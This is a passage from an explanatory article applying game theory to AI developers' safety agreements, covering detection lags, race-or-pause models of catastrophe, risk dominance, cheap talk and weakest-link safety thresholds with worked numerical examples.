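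Even if the agreement passes the repeated test, both developers may skip the tests forever, because that is also an equilibrium if each expects the other to do so. Suppose the lag is four quarters and each developer chooses between the grim trigger and always skipping. If both use the grim trigger, they get 50 each, and if both always skip, they get 30 each. If only one uses the trigger, it gets 12.3 and the other gets 47.7. R (50) is then larger than T (47.7), and P (30) is larger than S (12.3), so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

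### A model in which disaster ends the game

So far the example treats the danger as a recurring quarterly loss, but a catastrophe could put every developer out of business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes this possibility.

Each of the two firms can raise its capability at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and the safety level rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the safety level. Once that firm is above it, disaster arrives at some rate per unit of time (the hazard), which stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the safety level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

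Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Firms discount future profit at the rate r, and development itself costs nothing.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety level. If they pace together at speed g, there is never any danger and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). For each unit of initial profit, this is worth 1 / [r − g(α − β)]. If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but they face a hazard h, and racing is worth 1 / [r − (α − β) + h]. Comparing these two values gives the lower of two cutoffs for h:

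(1 − g)(α − β)

The higher cutoff comes from the position of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing from speed 1 to speed g, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if h is above

(1 − g)α

When the danger rises with distance, the paper converts it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the safety level would be worth the same. The cutoffs then give three ranges, for strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety:

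| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has the firms pacing forever from a level start |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not |

Pacing fails in the lowest range because a firm that races gets at least the value of an all-out race, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would get from pacing. Both firms prefer the race, so better monitoring would not help.

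In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range, between the cutoffs of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. One firm is at the safety level and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress, the follower catches up in 0.2 time units. If both then race, slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the follower instead paces after catching up, slowing is worth about 0.370. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

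### The longest lag that pacing can survive

The paper then assumes that a company keeps a new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no danger. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has left the agreed path, then races.

The paper's example at 0.9 has a hazard that rises with distance. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the longest tolerable lag can be worked out by hand. The formulas for profit and hazard give one firm these values from a level start:

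| Result for one firm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace (R) | 1 / 2.5 | 0.4000 |
| It races and the rival never reacts (T) | 1 / 2.4 | 0.4167 |
| Both race (P) | 1 / 2.9 | 0.3448 |
| It paces while the rival races (S) | 1 / 3.9 | 0.2564 |

T > R > P > S, so without retaliation this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps pacing for a time L and then races, the defector gets

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9

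The first term grows the longer the breach stays hidden. Pacing holds as long as B(L) is no larger than 0.4, the value of pacing together. Setting the two equal gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L ≈ 0.61 time units.

This is the same condition as in the quarterly testing game. The ratio (T − R)/(T − P) is 0.232, and e^(−2.4) replaces the discount factor for one unit of time. By the end of the lag, the defector has built a capability lead of about 0.30. It keeps this lead when the rival starts racing, and its profits stay about 36% higher than in a level race as long as no disaster happens.

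Repeating the calculation for other constant hazards shows how much the answer depends on the danger:

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is 1.0 or higher, a firm gains nothing by racing alone, even if its rival never finds out. The deviation margin is no longer negative, so the agreement can hold without retaliation. Below that level, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.6 needs to expect a response about seven times as fast as a firm that puts it at 0.9 does. Two firms can therefore disagree about how much monitoring the agreement requires just because they disagree about the danger.

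The model's time unit has no fixed length in months. If its discount rate of 3 per unit matches the testing example's discount factor of 0.8 a quarter, one unit is about 13 quarters and the lag of 0.61 units is about two years. A different discount rate would change the lag, so the assessor has to estimate the rate before using the result.

The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators placed inside companies. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that slow detection can make endless racing self-enforcing.

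The lag calculation also depends on a credible threat that a firm will join the race if it detects a breach. In the middle range, the paper's result requires that the hazard never exceed the higher cutoff, however far the firms get above the safety level. Racing is then always the best response to a rival that races, so the threat is credible. If the hazard keeps rising without limit, it may eventually deter the firm that is supposed to retaliate, and the result no longer applies.

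All these figures assume that the firms start level with safety. If they start above it, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pausing together is worth more than racing only if the firms are less than about 0.062 above the safety level. Two firms that started level with safety and raced would pass that point in 0.12 time units. An agreement that would have held at the start could therefore fail if the firms signed it slightly later.

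### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that there are only two firms, so neither has to consider whether a third will join the agreement. Both start from the same position and know the hazard, the speed of safety progress and each other's profit function. The calculation also assumes that internal models are harmless until deployment, which excludes accidents during training or internal use. If such accidents are likely, a secret race is more dangerous than the calculation suggests, both to the defector and to the rival that doesn't know about it.

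The model also simplifies safety progress, which continues at speed g whatever the firms do. A real developer can move researchers and computing power from capabilities to safety. If pacing sped up safety work, g would rise and both cutoffs would fall, which favours the agreement. Racing could also take resources away from safety work, in which case g would fall during a race and the danger would grow faster than in the model.

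The firms care only about profit, so an arrangement can suit both of them without being safe. The paper finds that under some middle-range conditions, if firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns racing above the safety level. Both firms earn more than they would from pacing, and each keeps to the arrangement because it expects the other to do so, but the public is exposed to a risk that pacing would avoid. An assessor who checks only whether an agreement is stable could approve one like this.

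The model also has no rule for choosing between racing and pacing in the middle range. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same gap in the economics of collusion, where theory can identify an industry's possible equilibria but doesn't predict which one will emerge.

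## Comparing the stable outcomes when developers doubt each other

In the running example with liability, each developer gets an illustrative payoff of 10 if both test and 6 if both skip testing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the deviation test doesn't rule out either one.

Joint testing is payoff-dominant, meaning every player prefers it to every other equilibrium. But a developer that doubts its rival may still skip testing, since it gets 0 if it tests alone and at least 6 if it skips, whatever its rival does.

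Payoff dominance does not account for this risk because it compares only R with P. If S were −1,000, joint testing would still be payoff-dominant, even though a developer would be risking a loss of more than 1,000 to gain 2.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined payoff dominance and risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), and gave priority to payoff dominance when the two conflict. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Harsanyi as writing in 1995 that an argument by Robert Aumann had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

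### The risk-dominance test

Risk dominance depends on how much a developer loses by guessing wrong about its rival. A developer loses R − T = 2 by skipping when its rival tests, and P − S = 6 by testing when its rival skips. The second loss is larger, so joint skipping is risk-dominant. When the two developers have different payoffs, the assessor multiplies their losses from deviating from each equilibrium and compares the products. In this example, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 for joint testing and 6 × 6 = 36 for joint skipping.

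The same comparison gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the rival complying at which complying is the best choice. If A thinks B will test with probability x, testing is worth 10x to A and skipping is worth 8x + 6(1 − x). These are equal when x = 6/8, so A should test only if it is at least 75% confident in B. In general:

belief threshold = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Compliance is risk-dominant when the threshold is below 50%. At even odds in the example, testing is worth 5 and skipping is worth 7.

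An agreement can pass the deviation test and still fail the risk-dominance test. In the August post's race to build superintelligence, with W = 10 and D = 90, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of losing control reaches 10%, but it becomes risk-dominant only at 2W/(2W + D), or about 18%. With the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, safety is an equilibrium once the probability of disaster reaches about 0.515, but risk-dominant only above about 0.66.

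Detection lags matter even more here than they did for the deviation test. Take the version of the example without liability, with a discount factor of 0.8 a quarter, where each developer chooses between the grim trigger and always skipping:

| Detection lag in quarters | Loss from wrongly leaving joint compliance | Loss from wrongly leaving joint defection | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 30% |
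| 2 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 54% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 73% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 89% |

Compliance is an equilibrium at all four lags but risk-dominant only at the shortest. A longer lag increases both the defector's profit and the loss to a developer that keeps testing, unaware that its rival has stopped.

The threshold is how confident each developer needs to be in the other, not a forecast of how confident it will be. A threshold of 75% is therefore no obstacle if the assessor has good evidence that each developer is 90% confident in the other. The 50% line is only a default for when nobody has such evidence. Three results in game theory, which rest on different assumptions, help to justify this default, which may otherwise look arbitrary.

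### How a small doubt can spread

Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin introduced p-dominance in 1995. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best choice whenever that player believes, with probability at least p, that the other will play its part. In the example, joint testing is 0.75-dominant and joint skipping is 0.25-dominant, so a developer is justified in skipping if it sees at least a 25% chance that the other will skip. With two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is ½-dominant. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) describes ½-dominance as one way to extend risk dominance to larger games.

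A low p matters because suspicion can pass through several layers of belief. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is short of cash and will skip the tests whatever happens, B skips them. If B has no such worry but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B does, A expects B to skip with probability 30%. A therefore skips too, although it has plenty of cash and would rather test. B may in turn suspect that A is thinking this way. Suspicion needs a probability of only 25% at each layer to spread like this, whereas confidence would need 75%.

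This argument suits a handful of labs well because it needs neither a large population nor a long history, and each lab knows things about its finances and plans that its rivals don't. But the argument fails if the doubt falls below 25% at any step, and two chief executives who have dealt with each other for years may doubt each other less than that. The assessor should therefore ask each developer how likely it thinks its rival is to comply, and how much confidence it thinks the rival has in it.

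### When each developer has its own estimate of the payoffs

In a global game, each player has a slightly different private estimate of the payoffs instead of knowing them exactly. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that this small change can remove one of the two equilibria.

Suppose the developers are unsure how much a lone defector would lose through liability. Call this loss L. The true value in the example is 4, T is 12 − L, and the loss from wrongly leaving joint testing is L − 2. Each developer makes its own estimate of L with a small error, and thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it. The reasoning then proceeds in steps:

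1. A developer whose estimate is below 2 skips whatever its rival does, because it thinks T is above 10.
2. A developer whose estimate is just above 2 thinks there is almost a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is below 2. Testing would gain it almost nothing if the rival tested and lose it 6 if the rival skipped, so it skips.
3. Each developer can work this out about the other. A developer with a slightly higher estimate then gives its rival about a 50% chance of skipping, and the argument repeats.

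The chain continues while L − 2 is less than 6, so it stops at L = 8. Both developers in the example have estimates close to 4, so both skip. More accurate estimates shorten each step but don't change the end point. The result agrees with the 50% test because the marginal developer always faces even odds.

*Playing it Safe* (2023) summarises the general result that, with two players, two choices and two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives as the errors shrink towards zero. It adds that the result doesn't show whether the same equilibrium would be selected if the players' attitude to risk changed. In the testing example, more caution would only make skipping more attractive, because skipping yields 8 or 6 while testing yields 10 or 0.

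If L is above 8, joint testing is risk-dominant, but the chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that developers will choose it. That guarantee would require some possible values of the uncertain payoff at which a developer would test even if its rival skipped. Liability for a lone defector can't produce such values because it doesn't change P or S.

The assumption of private estimates is realistic for AI developers, whose forecasts of market share and legal risk are mostly secret. The other assumptions are harder to accept. Companies would have to reason through many steps and trust their rivals to do the same. They would also have to lack reliable public numbers on which to base their estimates. If a law fixed the penalty and everyone knew the chance of being caught, the estimates would coincide, the chain of reasoning could not start, and both equilibria would return.

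### Rare mistakes over a long time

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed that players can arrive at the risk-dominant equilibrium without elaborate reasoning about beliefs. Players in their models respond to what others have recently done and occasionally make mistakes. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the system spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In a game with two players and two choices, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable.

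The reason is that it takes fewer mistakes to leave the equilibrium where every lab tests than the one where none do. Suppose six labs each play the testing game with all the others, and a lab's payoff is its average over the five pairings. Every quarter, each lab makes the best choice given what the other five did in the previous quarter, but sometimes does the opposite by mistake. If all six are testing and one slips, the others still see four of their five rivals (80%) testing, so they continue. If two slip in the same quarter, the labs that tested see only 60% of their rivals testing, and within two quarters nobody tests. Returning to the equilibrium where all six test would take five labs slipping in the same quarter.

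If each lab slips 10% of the time, universal testing lasts a little over two years on average, and universal skipping lasts about 4,500 years. If each slips 1% of the time, universal testing lasts about 170 years. The long-run prediction is the same at both rates, but at 1% it has little bearing on an industry whose technology changes every few months. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* makes the general point that long-run behaviour in such models depends on the number of players and the level of noise. The calculation assumes that labs slip independently. A funding crisis that affected several at once would end the agreement sooner.

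The same theory applies to a common safety threshold. In the earlier example with strict, medium and lax levels, lax is ½-dominant, meaning it is the best choice for a developer that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be lax. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* reports a theorem that when two players have the same finite set of choices, an equilibrium where both make a ½-dominant choice is stochastically stable. Developers who start at the strict level and make occasional mistakes would therefore tend to drift to the lax one, which gives both of them the lowest payoff of the three.

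Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, apply this approach to AI. Two players race to complete a number of development steps. Unsafe players work s times as fast as safe ones, and with probability p a disaster destroys an unsafe player's gains. If the final prize is near and large enough to outweigh earlier profits, the payoffs as a share of the prize are in the proportions

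- R = ½
- T = s(1 − p)
- P = s(1 − p)/2
- S = 0

Both developers do better when both work safely than when neither does, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. But safety is risk-dominant only when R + S is greater than T + P, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 33% and 67%, and a stag hunt when p is higher. Between 67% and 78%, mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium, but a developer who thinks the other is equally likely to work safely or unsafely does better by working unsafely.

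In a simulated population of 100 players who tend to imitate more successful players, unsafe players dominated 81% of the time at p = 75% and almost never at 90%. Frontier labs are far fewer than 100 and don't choose their safety policies by copying a randomly selected rival, so these percentages are weak evidence about them. The boundary of 1 − 1/(3s) follows from the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on the population in the same way. When the prize is distant, a player that starts safe and then copies its rival can sustain safety even if monitoring is weak.

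In all these models, players change their choices one at a time or without consulting each other. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) lets groups change their choices together, and its process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. This is a serious objection to using risk dominance for a few labs whose leaders can meet. However, groups in the model actually change their actions together, while leaders in a meeting can only promise to act.

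### Whether a promise to comply is informative

Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may tell the listener nothing. His example is a stag hunt with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, which has a belief threshold of 7/8. A player who promises to cooperate wants the other to cooperate whether or not it intends to keep the promise. If it cooperates, the other's cooperation gives it 9 instead of 0, and if it defects, 8 instead of 7. It would make the same promise in both cases, so the promise gives the other player no reason to change its mind.

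The argument applies to the testing agreement because T is 8 and P is 6. A developer that plans to skip testing earns 2 more if its rival tests than if its rival also skips, so it has an incentive to sign the agreement and praise it in public.

It applies to less formal statements too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Amodei agreed. Taken at face value, these answers mean that R is larger than T for both companies. But a company that intended to continue development while the others paused would also benefit if its rivals believed that it preferred a mutual pause.

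*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the example, a promise to test is self-committing, since R is larger than T, but not self-signalling. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's reasoning but suspect that talk would still do a lot to bring the players to the better equilibrium. They point out that two firms that invite each other to restrict output face the same problem, yet antitrust law treats such conversations as a danger.

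One reply to Aumann concerns timing. Charness quotes Farrell's view that Aumann's argument is compelling if a player chooses its action before its message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A player that hasn't yet decided can reason that if its rival believes the promise, keeping it is the best choice. In Charness's laboratory test, players cooperated much more when the message came first. An assessor can therefore check whether a developer made its promise before or after deciding what to do. A promise about models the developer hasn't yet trained comes before the decision. If the developer has already set a release date and told its investors, the promise comes after, and Aumann's objection is strongest.

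A different reply is to change the payoffs so that a defector no longer wants its rival to comply. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to collude would be self-signalling if the punishment left the defector sufficiently worse off than it would have been without any cooperation. In the testing example, this means T must fall below P, which is 6. That would happen if liability cost a lone defector more than 6 instead of 4. A developer that planned to skip testing would then prefer its rival to skip too, so it would have no reason to promise to test. Such a promise would therefore be more credible, and the rival would also need less confidence in it, because the belief threshold would fall from 75% to below 60%.

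### What changes when developers can watch each other stop

In a stag hunt, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, but a developer can sometimes move first and wait for the other to respond. *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models this possibility with two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profit depends on both firms' technology. But in *Racing to Ruin*, disaster comes only from advancing the frontier, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, while each continues to profit from what it has already built.

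If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain ceiling. A firm that continues raises its profit at some proportional rate but risks losing everything at the hazard rate. At the ceiling, the hazard rate has caught up with the rate of profit growth, so a firm would stop if its rival already had. A firm that stops there therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop too, and neither has a reason to go further. A promise to stop would not give the rival the same reason to stop, because only the act of stopping is visible and irreversible.

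Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In one of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and falls at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, so a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average. If the average delay is longer than 15 units, racing forever is an equilibrium, but so is stopping together. If it is shorter, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium. Each firm still wants the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling, but by less the faster news travels.

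These figures aren't estimates for AI. Firms in the example can tolerate such a long delay because racing forever is worth only 1.18 to them for each unit of current profit, while stopping together is worth 10.

Finally, the model adds doubt about the rival's character. Each firm may be rational or "crazy", meaning that it never stops whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these values:

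| Course of play for one firm | Value per unit of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now (R) | 10.00 |
| It races until it learns that its rival has stopped (T) | 5.45 |
| Both race forever (P) | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does (S) | 0.74 |

This is a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 0.44 / (0.44 + 4.55), or about 8.7%, which is also the boundary between low and middle trust. If a firm stops first and its rational rival stops after learning this, the first firm gets 3.24. A firm will risk stopping first once trust exceeds about 17%, where the high range begins.

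| Trust in the rival's rationality | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Low: below 8.7% | Every equilibrium is an endless race that ends in disaster |
| Middle: 8.7% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| High: above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium there is a limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop |

In the high range, the limit is the square of a ratio, which is the odds of rationality at the boundary divided by the odds the firms actually assign. At 50% trust, the limit is about 4%.

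In the middle range, each firm may think the other is likely enough to be rational for joint stopping to be worthwhile, but neither will stop first, so both will race if they expect a race. An assessor therefore needs to know both whether each developer thinks its rival is rational and what it expects a rational rival to do.

Better monitoring can make this worse. When a firm can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing until it has confirmation. Both firms then wait for confirmation and neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, joint stopping is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. With delays between 0.56 and 2.3, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. With delays below 0.56, the rival responds quickly enough that stopping first is worthwhile. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that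 depended on everyone stopping on the same day.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms can resume, the ceiling no longer applies, because the threat to restart can support a race beyond it or an earlier stop. Most pauses and delayed releases are easy to reverse. They also consider a danger that continues after development stops. Stopping then doesn't remove the risk a firm already faces, so only the growth of the risk restrains it. A uniformly higher level of danger can then prolong the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect.

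### Choosing between two ways of cooperating

So far there has been one cooperative outcome that both developers prefer. They may instead agree that they should test and disagree about which tests to use. Suppose test suite X suits A's models and suite Y suits B's, and neither developer accepts results from the other's suite. With illustrative payoffs, A's first:

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
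| **A uses X** | 10, 8 | 6, 6 |
| **A uses Y** | 6, 6 | 8, 10 |

Both developers choosing X is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Y. Neither is payoff-dominant, because the developers rank them differently. Leaving X alone would lose A 4 and B 2, while leaving Y alone would lose A 2 and B 4. The product of the losses is 8 in both cases, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the third equilibrium, the developers randomise, choose different suites five times in nine and expect about 7.3 each. Either would get 8 by agreeing to the suite the other prefers.

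Torges analyses this structure in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, for developers who want to keep their AI systems from fighting one another. If one developer moves first, or can credibly commit, the other gains nothing by refusing to follow. In a close race, each may have to decide before seeing what the other has done, and their choices may not match. Repetition can make coordination harder by giving each a reason to hold out. With a discount factor of 0.8, A loses 2 by insisting on X for one more quarter, but gains 2 in every later quarter if B then gives way, which is worth 8 today. Holding out for that quarter is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will then give way. B can make the same calculation about Y, and while both hold out they have no common test.

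Torges also argues that people agree more easily when they can't tell who will benefit from which arrangement. This is a reason to choose the test suite before anyone knows how the next models will score on it.

Talking helps less here than when interests coincide. Farrell and Rabin expect each side to argue for the outcome it prefers, and if A announces X while B announces Y, the messages cancel out. A focal point can then break the deadlock. This is an option that stands out to everyone, so each person expects the others to choose it. In Thomas Schelling's best-known example, people who had to meet in New York without having arranged a place tended to choose Grand Central Station. For developers, the focal point might be a test suite that a government institute already uses, a definition in an existing law, or a round number.

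A focal point gives developers a shared expectation, but it may be a poor choice. Farrell and Rabin imagine a town where the obvious meeting place is the diner at the railway station, which is worse than three other restaurants. People who can talk will avoid it, but those who can't talk or can't agree on another restaurant may all end up there. A legal minimum could have the same effect when developers are choosing a common safety threshold. If the law sets the minimum at the lax level and negotiations over anything stricter stall, each developer has good reason to expect its rivals to choose the lax level, and its best response is to do the same.

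## Repeating the comparison for many and unequal developers

In a two-player table, each developer has only one rival to judge. With five developers, each has four rivals, and the table does not show how many of them must comply before complying is a developer's better option. The table also gives every developer the same payoffs, so it can hide which one is most likely to break the agreement.

### How confident a lab must be in four others

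Suppose five labs are considering shared pre-deployment testing, with the illustrative payoffs from the running example. If enough of the others test, a lab gets 10 by testing and 8 by skipping. If too few test, it gets 0 by testing and 6 by skipping. Testing is the better choice only if the lab thinks there is more than a 75% chance that enough of the others will test.

In the most demanding case, all four other labs must test, perhaps because a single early release would draw customers away from everyone else. If each of the four tests independently with probability p, the chance that they all do is p⁴, which reaches 0.75 when p is about 93%. With three labs the figure is 87%, and with ten it is 97%. A lab that is 90% confident in each of its four rivals should still skip testing, because the chance that all four test is only 66%.

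It is a poor assumption that the labs' decisions are independent, because many of the same events affect them all. A fall in funding or a technical breakthrough could tempt several of them at once. Suppose each lab tests with probability 98% in calm conditions and 50% in a crisis, and a lab deciding whether to test puts the chance of calm at 80%. Each rival is then 88% likely to test, and the chance that all four do is 75%. If the lab needs a 75% chance that all four will test, 88% confidence in each is enough, because the failures tend to happen together. If the four always acted alike, 75% confidence in each would be enough.

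Correlation has the opposite effect if the agreement can survive several breaches. When a lab needs only one other lab to test, each of the others must be at least 29% likely to test if they act independently, and 75% likely if they always act alike. An assessor should therefore ask what could make several labs defect in the same quarter and estimate the chance of that directly, because multiplying separate estimates for each lab can give an answer that is too high or too low.

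### The uniform-belief rule

Often the assessor has no good evidence about p. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) derives a rule for this case, under which each player should choose whatever would be best if every possible number of others complying were equally likely.

With four others, the number complying can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each has a probability of one fifth. If complying pays once k of them comply, the chance of this is (5 − k)/5. The running example requires 75%:

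| Others that must comply (k) | Chance under the rule | Choice under the rule | Confidence needed in each lab, if independent | Liability needed for complying to pay under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Comply | 29% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 60% | Defect | 54% | 6 |
| 3 | 40% | Defect | 76% | 11 |
| 4 | 20% | Defect | 93% | 26 |

The last column shows how much a defector would have to lose through liability for the rule to favour complying. The loss in the example is 4, but it would have to be 8 with two labs and 26 with five labs that all depend on one another.

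The equal probabilities come from each lab's ignorance of where it ranks. Suppose each of the five labs privately estimates the liability and complies if its estimate is above some cutoff. A lab whose estimate is at the cutoff has no idea whether that estimate is the highest of the five, the lowest or somewhere between. The number of rivals with higher estimates, who will comply, is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. A lab well above the cutoff has reason to expect more compliance, but the rule still leads it to the right choice. As Morris and Shin point out, players can follow the rule without reasoning through many layers of beliefs about beliefs.

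*Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* extends the result beyond the kind of error assumed in the earlier models. The result holds if players cannot perfectly distinguish almost identical situations.

Two of the rule's conditions need checking. Complying must not become less attractive as more of the others comply. There must also be possible payoffs at which a developer would comply whatever the others did, and the two-developer example showed that liability for a defector cannot produce them. In the testing example, the rule is therefore better evidence that labs will skip testing than that they will test.

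As with two developers, public information can restore multiple equilibria. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this among recent criticisms of the global games approach and gives prices as an example. An auditor's published report might have the same effect on AI labs, since each lab would know that the others had read it. The assessor would then need evidence of what the labs expect one another to do.

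Adding labs does not always weaken an agreement. Suppose a lab's payoff is its average over separate pairings with each of the others, as in the earlier example of six labs and rare mistakes. Under the rule, the lab then expects half of the others to comply, however many there are, so the answer is the same as for two labs. The agreement's strength depends on how quickly the benefit of complying disappears as labs drop out. For a testing agreement, that speed depends on how many customers would leave a careful lab for the first rival to release early.

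### A common threshold as a weakest-link game

A common safety threshold may protect everyone only as well as the laxest developer observes it. Economists call this a weakest-link game. Each developer chooses a level of strictness, and its payoff is

a × (lowest level chosen by anyone) − b × (its own level)

Here a is what a developer gains from one more unit of shared safety, and b is what it gives up for one more unit of its own strictness. Vecon Lab's *Minimum Effort Coordination Experiment*, a program for running such games, notes that any common level is a Nash equilibrium as long as b is less than a. For each unit a developer goes above the common level, it loses b and gains nothing, and for each unit it goes below, it saves b but loses a.

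With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25 and levels from 0 to 10, each developer gets 7.5 if all choose the strictest level and 0 if all choose the laxest. A developer that drops one level below the others always loses 0.75, so the deviation test gives the same result for three labs as for fifty.

To compare the equilibria, game theorists use a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever developer changes its choice. In this game it is

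a × (lowest level) − b × (sum of all the levels)

If all N developers choose level x, this equals (a − Nb)x. It is largest at the strictest level when a is greater than N × b, and at the laxest level when a is smaller. For three labs, this is (1 − 0.75)x = 0.25x, so the theory predicts that they settle at the strictest level. For five, it is (1 − 1.25)x = −0.25x, so the theory predicts that they settle at the laxest. Four labs are exactly on the boundary. Settling at the laxest level costs each lab as much in a group of five as in a group of three, but in the larger group each lab has to rely on more of the others.

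The uniform-belief rule gives the same boundary. A developer that chooses one level higher loses b for certain and gains a only if all the others do the same, which has probability 1/N under the rule. The step is worth taking if a/N is greater than b.

Morris and Shin report that models with small private errors select the outcome with the highest potential in this game. In *Minimum-effort coordination games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) assume random errors in players' choices and find that play converges to an outcome analogous to the risk-dominant one as the errors vanish. The result is more credible because two different approaches support it, but a small error in b can still reverse the prediction. At b = 0.15, the formula predicts that a group of up to six labs will settle at the strictest level.

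Developers may also not know one another's costs. Li (2023) studies the game when each player's cost is private. The theory suggests that players initially choose lower levels than they would if everyone knew the costs, but that the difference fades as they converge on an equilibrium. Labs that revise a threshold only once or twice a year may take a long time to converge, and may choose lower levels until they do.

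### When one developer has different payoffs

Now suppose that four of the five labs are as before, but the fifth, E, is based in a country where it faces no liability. Its other payoffs are the same. All the numbers are illustrative:

| Developer | All test (R) | It alone skips (T) | Deviation margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 10 | 10 + 6 − 4 − 4 = 8 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 | −2 |

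E gains 2 by skipping when everyone else tests, so universal compliance is no longer a Nash equilibrium, even though only E's row has changed. If each of the other labs does better by complying only when all four of its rivals comply, and they know E's payoffs, they will expect E to skip and will skip too.

An assessor who used an average developer would miss this. The five values of T average 8.8, which is below 10, so the agreement would appear to pass. The test has to use the smallest margin of any party rather than the average.

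Other differences can have the same effect. A follower with few customers of its own may be able to take more business than a leader could. If skipping would win it 9 instead of 6, T rises to 11 and its margin is −1, even with full liability. An open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download and run, cannot recall a model after release or control how people use it. It may therefore have to withhold a model that a rival could release with extra monitoring. If this reduces its R from 10 to 7, its margin is also −1.

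Developers can also differ in their estimates of risk, and the more developers there are, the more likely at least one is to be an outlier. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of thinking the danger too small to justify testing, two developers will both take it seriously 81% of the time, but five will all do so only 59% of the time.

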